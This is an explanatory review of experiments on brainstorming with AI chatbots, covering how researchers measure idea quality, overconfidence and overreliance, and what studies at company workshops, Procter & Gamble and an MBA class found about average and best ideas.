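# Generating ideas with AI: effects on idea quality, confidence and judgement

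## How do researchers measure ideas, confidence and reliance on AI?

Idea generation, or ideation, means producing candidate answers to an open problem before choosing one to develop, as a marketing team does when looking for a new product or a novelist when looking for a plot. Many people now do part of this work with a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers have run experiments to learn whether the ideas improve, whether people become overconfident in them, and whether people can still tell good ideas from poor ones afterwards. Interest in these questions comes partly from a much-cited study of company teams, in which ChatGPT users produced average ideas and felt more confident. A larger field experiment found AI users less confident. Whether these results conflict depends partly on how the researchers defined good ideas and confidence.

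### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, give everyone the same open-ended task, and ask raters who do not know which ideas had AI help to judge the results. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran a simple version online. They asked people to write short stories, gave some of them story ideas from a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot), and had raters judge how creative, well written and enjoyable the stories were.

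People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being keener, more skilled or more hurried. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot tends to even out these differences in a large group. Raters who know a chatbot helped may mark an idea down on principle or up out of enthusiasm, and withholding that information avoids this bias.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a more elaborate experiment, held in mid-2024 at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In it, 791 commercial and research staff worked on real product problems from their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Participants didn't know that colleagues were working under other conditions. Experts in business and technology scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for quality, novelty and feasibility, with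 an average of more than three experts per proposal.

In this literature, "idea quality" means scores like these. Researchers often convert them to standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations moves an average proposal from beating 50% of the comparison group's proposals to beating about 65%.

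The Procter & Gamble design also let the researchers study how people choose ideas separately from how they generate them. Participants wrote five ideas, picked one, and developed it into a full proposal. Selection accuracy is how often people pick the one of their own ideas that independent raters score highest. A random pick from five ideas would be right one time in five.

Even a careful design may not fully isolate the effect of AI. The AI users at Procter & Gamble also received an hour of training in how to prompt the tool, so the experiment estimates the combined effect of the tool and the training. Their proposals were also more than twice as long as those of people working alone without AI, who averaged about 380 words. The raters knew nothing about the AI, but they could see the length of each proposal, which may have influenced their scores.

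### Trousers and toothpaste

Many laboratory studies use a much smaller exercise, the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using trousers as a makeshift flag. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) gave 460 people two minutes per object, drawing from a list of five (a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle). They told participants that their ideas "don't have to be practical or realistic" so long as they were creative.

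This produced 9,457 ideas. Kumar and colleagues scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5 using a language model that other researchers had trained on human ratings. The model's scores correlated with human ones at 0.81 overall, where 1 would be a perfect match, and above 0.88 for the five chosen objects. Kumar and colleagues also counted each person's ideas and measured how much the ideas in a set differed from one another (idea diversity). Diversity needs its own score because a set of dull ideas can still be varied. To calculate it, they turned each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measured how far apart the lists were.

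Unlike the alternate uses task, a product-design task requires practical ideas. A new toothpaste has to be something that a company can make and people want, so a silly suggestion counts against the participant. The Procter & Gamble staff knew their markets and spent a working day on the exercise, and the best proposals would be shown to the heads of their business units. The alternate uses task is quick, easy to repeat and isolates the initial generation of ideas, but it rewards novelty with little regard for usefulness, and participants don't develop their ideas. A chatbot could therefore easily help with one task and not the other.

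### Three kinds of overconfidence

Everyday speech treats overconfidence as a single fault. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three:

- Overestimation concerns one's own performance. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score.
- Overplacement concerns rank. A student who thinks she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
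- Overprecision means being too certain. When researchers ask for ranges that people are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the true figure falls inside less than half the time.

The first two often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses about both shift towards what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others shift more. Suppose a whole class expects to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is easy and everybody scores 9. A typical student might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her score but believing she beat the class. On a hard quiz where everybody scores 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, overestimating her score but believing she did worse than the class.

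If this is right, a chatbot that makes a task feel easier could lead people to underestimate how well they did while overestimating how they rank against others. Two studies that each measured only one of these judgements would then report opposite effects on "confidence", and both could be correct.

Researchers can detect errors in a group's expectations about rank without marking anyone's work. If 40 of 100 people expect to place in the top 10, at least 30 of them are wrong. All 40 may be wrong if the ten best people are among the other 60. In the Procter & Gamble study, participants indicated whether they expected to place in the top 10% after submitting their proposals. Their answers are useful for studying overplacement but provide little evidence about the other two forms of overconfidence. The AI users also had to guess who their rivals were, because they didn't know that some colleagues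 were working without the tool.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches actual performance. In the example above, the group as a whole would look well calibrated if exactly ten people expected a top-ten place, even if they were the wrong ten. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that psychologists therefore distinguish calibration from resolution, the ability of confidence judgements to tell correct performance from incorrect. Resolution probably matters more to someone choosing among a chatbot's suggestions. A person who rates every idea two points too high can still pick the best one, because the ideas stay in the right order, which isn't guaranteed when ratings are only right on average.

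### Confidence in what, and when?

Researchers use different questions to measure people's confidence in themselves, their confidence in an idea and their trust in AI, because a person can doubt her own creativity but still think well of her proposal and trust the chatbot that wrote half of it. Questionnaires on creative self-efficacy measure a person's belief that they can produce creative ideas. The top-10% question concerns the finished idea, and surveys of trust concern the AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues add another kind of self-confidence, which is confidence in one's ability to prompt the system and judge its output. Someone who is rightly confident in her ability to write a proposal could still overestimate her ability to check one.

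The timing of a question also matters, because people report their expectations before a task and judge how it went afterwards. Kumar and colleagues asked people at both points to complete the sentence "I am more creative than X% of humans". The average answer at the start was 48, close to the 50 that a group would average if its members judged their rank accurately. By the end it had fallen in every group, including the people who had worked without AI. Without that comparison group, the drop among AI users would have looked like an effect of the AI.

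### Overreliance with and without a right answer

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person in a hurry may rely on a tool she doesn't much trust. Overreliance is easy to define when a question has a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, gives the usual definitions that people overrely when they accept incorrect advice and underrely when they reject correct advice.

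Kumar and colleagues' second experiment used a task that fits this scheme. Participants saw three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "book". If an AI suggested "bench" and a participant typed it in, she would clearly have relied on the AI too much.

Researchers measure reliance on AI in several ways. They can count how often people's answers agree with the AI's, though a person may already have held the same view. They can also ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice, then count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 by the AI and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

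These measures don't carry over neatly to idea-generation tasks such as finding a new use for a shoe. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A chatbot's reply can be good in parts, and a user may keep its general direction but discard its wording. In a long exchange, there may be no single moment of acceptance or rejection to score, and there are no correct answers to check against.

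For open tasks, overreliance has to mean accepting AI output when one's own judgement or further work would have given a better result. This is hard to measure because researchers can't observe the idea that the same person would have reached alone. A control group provides that comparison on average, but not for any one user. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, so that a person who relied on the chatbot and missed her goal counts as having overrelied. This helps, but she might have missed her goal without the chatbot too.

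One way to measure overreliance is to plant errors in the AI's suggestions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people for alternate uses of a paperclip. They offered ten cents for each plausible use and a further $2 if all twenty were plausible. An AI window showed twenty ready-made suggestions. Ten were sound, such as resetting a router. The researchers classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. Overreliance was the number of impossible uses a person submitted.

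This gives a clean count only because the researchers turned an open task into one with right answers, some of which are debatable. The "impossible" list includes weighing down paper and picking a deadbolt lock, and a participant who thought those were possible would score as overreliant. The only penalty for a bad entry was a lost chance at the $2, so some people may have sensibly padded their lists.

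### What researchers measure instead

When researchers cannot plant errors, they use other measures of reliance, the most direct of which is raters' scores. If people with AI produce worse ideas than people without it, they relied on it too much, at least on average. Scores can also show that people relied on AI too little. Kumar and colleagues gave one group lists of AI ideas with an average originality of 3.25 out of 5. The ideas those people submitted averaged nearly half a point less, so they would have scored higher on originality by copying the AI's ideas.

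Another substitute is the share of AI text that people keep. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the researchers counted a sentence in the final proposal as AI-written if it was at least 90% similar to one the tool had produced, leaving out anything that came from the person's own prompts. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text, while a noticeable minority kept none. The researchers warn that keeping most of the text doesn't necessarily mean someone was passive, since they may have steered the tool through many rounds and checked each result before pasting it in. A score of zero is just as ambiguous, because a person can take the central idea from a chatbot and write it up in their own words.

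Measures of similarity can pick up some of that hidden influence. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story by O. Henry, with an AI suggestion on one task and none on the other. They compared each text with the suggestion in several ways, including the proportion of distinct words the two shared and how close their meanings were, measured with embeddings. As a baseline, they made the same comparisons for people who had never seen the suggestion. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.68 with the suggestion and 0.64 without it, a gap too small to rule out chance, so nearly all of the resemblance came from writing about the same story. Shared vocabulary, however, was higher with the suggestion, at 10.8% compared with 9.3%. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where the borrowing is shown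 to have done harm.

Another test measures how well people perform without AI after using it. Kumar and colleagues gave people three rounds with or without AI help, then a minute of the video game Snake as a distraction, then a new object with no help for anyone. A gap between the groups in that last round reflects the lasting effect of the earlier help. It doesn't show whether using the AI was a mistake at the time, and it may not matter to someone who will always have a chatbot available. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes a related way to estimate how much of the mental work a person has handed to the tool. Higher scores generally went with poorer understanding of the task, and the researchers suggest setting the threshold for overreliance at the point where understanding becomes unacceptably poor. Some people, however, relied heavily on the AI to learn an unfamiliar coding task, which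 may have been appropriate.

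## What did the study of company teams using ChatGPT find?

Kian Gohar and Jeremy Utley conducted the much-cited study of company teams using ChatGPT. Gohar runs GeoLab, a leadership-development firm, and Utley teaches creativity and entrepreneurship at Stanford. Their results reached a wide audience through *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity* (2024), a four-page article in the March/April issue of Harvard Business Review. Teams with ChatGPT produced slightly more ideas than teams without it, but their ideas were no better overall. The teams with ChatGPT still came away more confident in their ability to solve problems. Gohar and Utley have also described the study in many interviews, though not always in the same way.

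### How the study worked

Gohar's firm was already coaching company teams through difficult problems when ChatGPT came out, and he suspected the chatbot would give them better ideas. He and Utley tested this with hundreds of employees in Europe and the US, and they describe the test most fully in a Stanford podcast (Abrahams, Utley and Gohar, 2024). The employees worked on real problems from their own organisations, and half the participants in each workshop had ChatGPT. The executives who had supplied the problems then graded every idea from A (spectacular) to D (not worth pursuing), without knowing which ideas came from the ChatGPT teams.

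Motion, an advertising-software company that interviewed Utley, describes the study's size in *Brainstorming with AI for performance advertising*. Four companies took part, two in Europe and two in the US, with up to 60 employees from each. The employees worked in small teams on problems such as developing internal training or selling more to other businesses. There were at most 240 people, but the number of teams matters more because teammates build on each other's ideas. If each team had five members, there were no more than 48 teams, 24 of them with ChatGPT. With so few teams, a modest difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

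Beyond the Prompt's *New Research* (2025), a written summary of an episode of Utley's own podcast, describes sessions of about two hours in which both groups had a facilitator and brainstormed with established creativity techniques. The ChatGPT teams also had a brief introduction to prompting. Participants thought they were just attending a useful workshop and didn't know that other teams were working under different conditions. This summary is second-hand and may contain mistakes. For example, it refers to a "peer-reviewed paper" but names no journal, while a *Financial Times* column from the time describes a working paper.

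The ChatGPT teams had more help than most office workers get. Utley told Abrahams that, besides the introduction to prompting, they had a dossier that the problem's owner had prepared for uploading to ChatGPT. A lack of information about the company is therefore unlikely to explain the disappointing results.

The executives who graded the ideas knew what their companies could use, but they may also have had solutions they already favored, and a second executive might have graded the same ideas differently. According to the Beyond the Prompt summary, the graders wrongly assumed that the best ideas had come from the ChatGPT teams. If some graders guessed which teams had used ChatGPT, for instance from the way a team presented its ideas, this assumption would probably have raised the ChatGPT teams' grades. Failed blinding is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

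The abstract and the interviews omit several details that a reader would need to judge the study:

- how Gohar and Utley decided who got ChatGPT
- how many teams there were, and how large
- how many people graded each idea, and how closely they agreed
- what the confidence questions asked
- which version of ChatGPT the teams used

The most important of these is how participants were assigned. Gohar says that half of them had ChatGPT, but not whether he and Utley assigned them at random, as *The Cybernetic Teammate* did at Procter & Gamble. If the assignment wasn't random, the two groups may have differed from the start.

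Motion's article mentions an "open-source version of ChatGPT", which has never existed, so it probably means the free one. The sessions must have taken place between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the working paper's publication in early 2024, so whichever version the teams used was much weaker than current chatbots.

### More ideas, but fewer at the extremes

Motion reports that teams using ChatGPT produced 8% more ideas on average. At that rate, a team that would have produced 25 ideas without ChatGPT would produce 27 with it.

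The grades moved towards the middle. Utley told Motion that the ChatGPT teams had fewer bad ideas but also fewer "A+ ideas". The *Financial Times* columnist Andrew Hill similarly wrote of the working paper, in *Can AI make brainstorming less mind-numbing?*, that teams using AI tended to produce fewer really good and really bad answers. Neither article gives the share of ideas at each grade, so the loss of top ideas could have been large or very small.

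Such a shift can leave average quality unchanged. Suppose a team without ChatGPT has 20 ideas and gets four As, six Bs, six Cs and four Ds, while a team with ChatGPT gets two As, eight Bs, eight Cs and two Ds. Counting an A as four points and a D as one, both teams average 2.5. A company looking for one outstanding idea would prefer the first team's list, but a company that only needs something workable and has to read the whole list might prefer the second.

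### Did the ChatGPT teams do worse?

According to the abstract of *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity*, the ChatGPT teams produced "only modestly more ideas" and their solutions were not of higher quality overall. In a March 2024 radio interview, Marketplace's *The secret to using AI at work?*, Gohar also said that the AI teams had made only modest gains.

Utley has since judged the AI teams more harshly. In an interview with Charter, a publication about the workplace, he said that they underperformed unassisted teams "in most cases" and did worse on the volume, variation, novelty and usefulness of their ideas. In *Don't Just Use AI, Collaborate With It*, a joint interview with Gohar for ai:sight, he also said that AI teams "performed worse". According to the Beyond the Prompt summary, the AI teams often produced fewer ideas than the others, which at first sight contradicts the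 abstract.

Part of the difference may come from what Utley had hoped for. He told Charter he had wondered whether AI would make teams two or even a hundred times as creative, and an 8% increase is a failure by that standard. He also cares most about the best ideas. His book *Ideaflow* argues that companies find winners by generating a huge number of ideas and testing them, so he would probably consider fewer A-grade ideas a worse result even if the average hadn't changed.

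Most ChatGPT teams may also have done worse while a few did much better. Suppose every team without ChatGPT had 25 ideas, while seven out of ten ChatGPT teams had 24 and the other three had 34. The ChatGPT average would be 27, or 8% higher, even though most of those teams had fewer ideas. Utley said something consistent with this in an October 2024 interview, Awesome at Your Job's *Getting the most out of generative AI at work with Jeremy Utley*: a small subset of the people who used AI had outperformed. Only team-by-team results could show whether this happened.

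Without those results, it is safer to rely on the abstract than on interviews given months later. The abstract supports the claim that ChatGPT did not improve quality overall, but only the interviews support the claim that it made most teams worse.

### Who benefits from the explanation

Gohar and Utley blame the way people used ChatGPT. "It's not the tech that is the problem," Gohar told Marketplace. They say most teams treated ChatGPT like a search engine and settled for the first acceptable answer.

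Both men offer training that addresses this problem. In the same interview, Gohar promoted a "conversational AI drill coach" and said that teams were improving their AI skills tenfold in ten days. Utley ended his Awesome at Your Job interview by recommending his own two-week course of daily AI drills. Their commercial interest gives more reason to doubt their explanation than their results. They expected large gains from AI and teach others to use it, so they had little reason to invent a disappointing finding but more reason to conclude that the remedy was training.

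Gohar and Utley's evidence for the explanation comes from looking back at the teams that did well. Gohar told ai:sight that a few teams consistently got better ideas from AI than the rest, and that those teams had given the chatbot context and gone back and forth with it. This may be why they succeeded, but Gohar and Utley don't describe assigning any teams to work this way. Capable, motivated people might both question a chatbot more closely and have better ideas anyway. With only a few successful teams, the pattern could also be a coincidence. According to You Are Not So Smart's *How a pernicious cognitive bias limits our ability to use chatbots properly* (2024), Gohar and Utley then based a five-step method for working with AI on this research, so the study can't also count as a test of the method.

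### The most satisfied participants

Utley told Charter that, among the AI users, "the people who were most satisfied were the people who did least well" and the least satisfied did best. He told Awesome at Your Job that AI had felt like magic to the people who underperformed and like work to those who did well. Gohar compared the successful teams' experience to going back to the gym after a long break, which is unpleasant at first but worthwhile. Hill, in a more restrained column on the working paper, reports that the teams that produced A-grade answers with AI found it harder work than those that settled for "good enough" ideas.

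Hill's version is about effort and Utley's is about satisfaction, neither of which is quite the same as confidence. A team can finish a session tired and annoyed with ChatGPT but sure that it has found an excellent idea, or enjoy the session and still be realistic about its ideas. The interviews don't show that the most confident people did worst. That finding would be more troubling than a general rise in confidence, because anyone using confidence to choose between proposals would tend to pick the poorer ones. The interviews also give no figures for how strongly satisfaction and performance were related, and with so few teams, two or three unhappy but successful ones could have created the impression that less satisfied teams did better.

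### More confidence without better ideas

Gohar and Utley asked participants before and after the session how they felt about collaboration, problem solving and generating ideas. Utley told Abrahams that they wanted to compare the effect of an ordinary brainstorming session with that of one that included AI.

According to the abstract, the ChatGPT teams gained "greater confidence in their problem-solving abilities". It gives no figure for the rise and doesn't make clear whether their confidence rose more than the other teams' did or only rose from its starting level. A larger rise than the other teams' would suggest that ChatGPT was responsible. Otherwise, the increase might only be an effect of taking part in a workshop.

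If ChatGPT did cause the rise, managers who evaluate these tools by surveying staff could be misled. Staff surveyed after an AI workshop would have said they felt better at solving problems, and their company might have concluded that their ideas had improved, even though the grades showed that they hadn't.

The rise in confidence still doesn't prove that anyone was overconfident, because it doesn't show how accurately people rated themselves at the start. Someone who rates her problem-solving at 4 out of 10, when a fair score would be 7, can raise her rating to 6 with no change in ability. She is still underestimating herself, but her rating is more accurate than before.

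The confidence question and the grades also measured different things. Participants reported on their ability to solve problems, while the executives graded one afternoon's ideas. People who had just learned to use a new tool may have had good reason to feel more capable in general, particularly if it saved time. Utley told ai:sight that a team without AI might take 30 minutes to reach a good idea, whereas the AI teams thought they had a pretty good one within about five. He considers this a fault because the AI teams then stopped looking. But for a routine problem, where a B-grade answer is enough, a person who can get one in five minutes has become better at solving it.

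Gohar and Utley could have tested whether the teams were overconfident by asking each one to predict its grades, then comparing the predictions with the executives' grades. A team that expected five As and received one would have overestimated its work. If most of the ChatGPT teams expected to beat the average team and most of them didn't, they would have overplaced themselves. But the questions Utley describes were about attitudes, and he mentions no predictions.

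## Does AI remove the bad ideas, the best ideas or both?

In Gohar and Utley's study of company teams, ChatGPT users produced fewer ideas graded as failures and fewer graded as outstanding. Having fewer outstanding ideas matters most to a company that will launch one product from a list of fifty, because it needs one excellent idea and won't build the other 49.

### Four routes to a better winner

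Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organisations looking for something new would prefer "99 bad ideas and 1 outstanding idea to 100 merely good ideas". A factory would prefer 100 good units, since it has to scrap the bad ones.

Girotra and colleagues treat each new idea as a random draw from a range of possible qualities. Four things then determine how good the chosen idea will be:

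- the number of ideas
- their average quality
- the variance in their quality, which is a measure of how widely the scores spread
- how well people can tell which ideas are best

Variation in idea quality is useful here because people lose almost nothing by discarding a very bad idea before developing it, and they still get the full value of an unusually good one.

An experiment compared two ways of brainstorming with 44 students, who worked in groups of four to invent products for other students. Every student tried both methods. In one, the group worked together for the whole half hour, and in the other, its members worked alone for the first ten minutes. Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas and a higher average quality, with no clear difference in the variance of quality. The quality advantage was much larger for each group's five best ideas than for its average idea,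 so comparing only averages would have understated the benefit. A study of AI that reports only averages could likewise understate AI's effect on the best ideas, or overstate it if AI raises the average but narrows the spread.

### When a better average gives a worse winner

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose ideas from people working without AI average 5.0 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With AI, the average rises to 5.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.8. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve and are independent, so one good idea doesn't make the next more likely to be good.

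By most standards the AI has helped. A quarter of the unaided ideas score below 4, compared with only 3% of the aided ones. But the expected score of the best idea in a set is the average plus some multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple depends only on the number of ideas, and is about 1.16 for five ideas and 1.87 for twenty:

- Best of five unaided ideas: 5.0 + 1.16 × 1.5 = 6.7
- Best of five aided ideas: 5.5 + 1.16 × 0.8 = 6.4
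- Best of twenty aided ideas: 5.5 + 1.87 × 0.8 = 7.0

If two people have five ideas each, the one without AI can expect her best idea to be better than the AI user's, even though her typical idea is worse. The AI user needs about eleven ideas to match that. A chatbot can supply them in a minute or two, but only if the user keeps asking. An 8% increase in the number of ideas, like the one in the company-team study, would hardly help, since going from 25 ideas to 27 with AI raises the expected best score by less than 0.03 points.

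The answer also depends on how good an idea has to be. If the company will only launch an idea that scores above 7, twenty aided ideas have a 46% chance of including one, compared with 38% for five unaided ideas. If the score must be above 8, the chances are 2% for the twenty aided ideas and 11% for the five unaided ones. A company that needs an exceptional idea might therefore do better with the shorter, more uneven list of unaided ideas.

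These calculations assume that somebody can recognise the best idea. A person who picks at random can expect an average idea, and the average is higher with AI. Girotra and colleagues found that their students weren't much better than random at recognising the best ideas. The correlation between the groups' rankings of their own ideas and the independent raters' scores was below 0.2 at best. If people's judgements of the ideas in the example had a correlation of 0.2 with the true scores, the idea they chose from five would score about 5.3 without AI and 5.7 with it. The wider spread of ideas without AI leads to a better choice only when that correlation is above about 0.6. Losing the best ideas therefore matters little to people who wouldn't have spotted them, and more to a company that can test its ideas on customers before choosing.

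The example assumes that the ideas' scores are independent, which favours the chatbot because twenty ideas from the same program may be variations on a few themes. Girotra and colleagues note that similar ideas tend to be of similar quality. If the scores of any two aided ideas had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of twenty would fall from 7.0 to about 6.6, slightly below the expected best of five unaided ideas.

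### Did Procter & Gamble's staff lose their best ideas?

The Procter & Gamble experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate* is a good test of whether AI narrows the spread of idea quality, because every person or pair had to produce exactly five initial ideas. AI users therefore could not gain an advantage by producing more ideas. Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist. The tool ran on GPT-4, except in the July sessions, which used the newer GPT-4o.

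The four conditions produced 550 final proposals. The table shows the average quality of each group's proposals, relative to those from people working alone without AI, and the share that ranked in the top tenth of all proposals.

| Condition | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
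| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A typical proposal from a solo AI user would score higher than about 64% of those from solo workers without AI. Raters also gave the AI users' proposals higher marks for novelty, but feasibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

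Longer proposals probably don't explain the gains. Among people without AI, length was unrelated to quality. The AI users' initial ideas were already better on average, before anyone had written a full proposal.

The researchers compared the best and worst of each set of five initial ideas. The gap was about the same in all four conditions. In the invented example, AI would cut this gap from 3.5 points to 1.9. The Procter & Gamble result is closer to what the example would show if AI raised the average to 5.5 and left the standard deviation at 1.5. The expected best of five would then be 7.2, half a point higher than without AI.

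This is good evidence that AI doesn't make one person's ideas more alike in quality. However, the article doesn't say who scored the initial ideas, although it describes the rating of the final proposals in detail. The comparison also covers only the spread within each set of five ideas, not the spread between people. A chatbot could give each employee ideas of varied quality while making different employees' lists more alike in quality.

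Something similar may have happened to people working alone. The standard errors that the researchers report for average quality imply that the standard deviation of final proposals was about 15% smaller for solo AI users than for solo workers without AI, with no such narrowing for pairs. This is a rough calculation, and part of the difference could be chance. Even if the narrowing is real, solo AI users had a higher average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, solo workers without AI would be ahead only among roughly the best 1% of proposals.

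The top-tenth results are consistent with this. Among proposals by solo workers, 7.7% of those written with AI reached the top tenth, which isn't significantly more than the 5.8% of those written without it. If AI had raised every solo proposal by 0.37 standard deviations, about 11% or 12% would have reached the top tenth.

Pairs with AI did better, and the researchers emphasise that they were roughly three times as likely as solo workers without AI to reach the top tenth. That comparison combines the effect of AI with the effect of having a colleague. Comparing them with pairs without AI is a fairer test of AI, and that difference, 15.0% against 9.5%, could also be chance. Only about 19 pairs with AI and 11 without it reached the top tenth, so a handful of proposals could change the result. Top proposals also weren't one of the two main questions the researchers registered before the experiment.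 The results give little reason to think that AI led to fewer of the best proposals at Procter & Gamble, but they don't establish that it led to more.

### GPT-4 against a class of MBA students

Three researchers who had developed the best-idea framework later applied it to AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from an MBA class in 2021, before chatbots were widely available. The students had to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. One of their ideas was a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds down for walking.

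The researchers took 200 of the students' ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200 in May 2023. They gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the students, and for half of its ideas they also showed it six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, without knowing where the ideas came from. About 20 people rated each idea, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0% ("definitely would not purchase") to 100% ("definitely would purchase").

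The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them. The spread was similar in all three groups, so the best ideas improved along with the average. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, and the students produced the other five.

Terwiesch and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's advantage was concentrated at one end of the quality range. The advantage was 10.6 percentage points among the weakest ideas (the 5th percentile), 5.8 points at the median and 8.0 points at the 90th percentile. GPT-4 therefore had fewer bad ideas and more good ones, so the grades had not moved towards the middle.

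To test whether GPT-4 was only better at pitching its ideas, the researchers had it rewrite the students' 200 ideas in its own style and showed the two versions to new raters. Rewriting made no significant difference, and the results rule out an average benefit of more than 2.3 points, which is well short of GPT-4's original lead. But MBA students may already write good pitches, so the same rewriting might do more for other people's ideas.

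The rewriting test also shows how much purchase ratings can vary between tests. The students' original ideas averaged 55.6% in this test, but 40.4% when a different group of raters saw them mixed with GPT-4's ideas. The researchers don't explain the difference. Raters may have judged the students' ideas more harshly beside GPT-4's stronger ones, or the raters in the rewriting test may just have been more generous. The ratings are therefore better for comparing ideas within one test than for predicting sales.

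GPT-4 did worse on novelty. Another group of raters scored the students' ideas at 40.6% for novelty and GPT-4's at about 36%. When the researchers divided all 400 ideas at the median for each measure, the two sources turned out to be good at different things:

| Ideas with | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High purchase intent and high novelty | 48 | 48 |
| High purchase intent and low novelty | 30 | 74 |
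| Low purchase intent and high novelty | 69 | 34 |
| Low purchase intent and low novelty | 53 | 44 |

GPT-4's lead came from largely familiar products that people would buy. The students produced many more ideas that were novel but that few people wanted. For ideas that were both novel and wanted, GPT-4 and the students did equally well. A shop choosing its stock would probably prefer GPT-4's list, but an inventor hoping to create a new kind of product would have less reason to.

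### More valuable but less novel

An earlier contest produced a similar split. In *The Crowdless Future*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) asked for business ideas for the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials they would otherwise throw away. According to Boussioux's slides on the project, *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving* (2024), they worked with an AI company, Continuum Lab, and the freelancing site Freelancer.com. The contest attracted 125 people from around the world.

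The researchers also produced solutions by prompting GPT-4. They call these "human-AI" solutions because people wrote and guided the prompts, but the contestants weren't working with a chatbot. Sometimes the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question many times independently, and sometimes they told it to make each new solution different from the previous ones. Three hundred evaluators then each judged 13 solutions from a pool of 234.

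The evaluators rated the human-AI solutions higher for financial value, environmental value and overall quality. The people in the contest did better on novelty, both on average and among the most novel solutions. AI therefore fell short at the top of the range, but only on novelty. Asking GPT-4 for a different solution each time gave better results than making independent requests.

Other experiments have had mixed results on novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Koivisto and Grassini in which chatbots beat the average person at the alternate uses task, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. They also cite a 2024 study by Joosten and colleagues in which ChatGPT's packaging ideas were more novel than those of professionals, though that study relied on one expert's ratings. At Procter & Gamble, novelty rose along with quality. One possible reason is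 that staff knew what their business units had already tried and could steer the tool away from it, whereas GPT-4 had no such guidance in the student-product study.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could help settle whether AI raises average quality. We would learn little from it about the best ideas unless it also pooled the spread of scores. Terwiesch and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of idea diversity, but not of quality.

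### Are the ideas that AI misses any good?

The students' unpopular novel ideas raise the possibility that AI mostly leaves out bad ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found some support for this. The further a student's idea was in meaning from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. The relationship was fairly weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in purchase intent, so many of the distant ideas must still have done well.

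Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, studied the same question with other tasks and reached a more favourable view of human ideas. Their "blind spots" are ideas that people have but AI rarely produces. They looked for them in three kinds of writing:

- 8,685 college admissions essays, all written before ChatGPT was available
- unusual uses for a brick or a knife
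- advice to Becky, a student whose roommate is stealing food from the pizzeria where they both work

For each task, they had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write comparable responses, then compared each human response with a sample of 120 AI responses. A response scored highly on their measure if it was far from any cluster of AI responses, or if it fell between clusters without clearly belonging to one. Using a brick to build a wall would score low because so many responses involve building. Their examples of ideas that would score higher are grinding the brick up to make dye and stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga".

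AI does not seem to leave out only bad ideas. If it did, the human responses furthest from the AI's should have been worse than the rest. Moon and colleagues found that these responses did better on five of nine outcomes, with no clear difference on the other four.

The relationship was largest for the creativity of the essays. An essay one standard deviation further into the blind spots scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. For the advice to Becky, human-rated originality was a fifth of a standard deviation higher for the same difference. The relationships with the essay writers' admissions-test scores and later college grades were much smaller, at 0.10 and 0.05.

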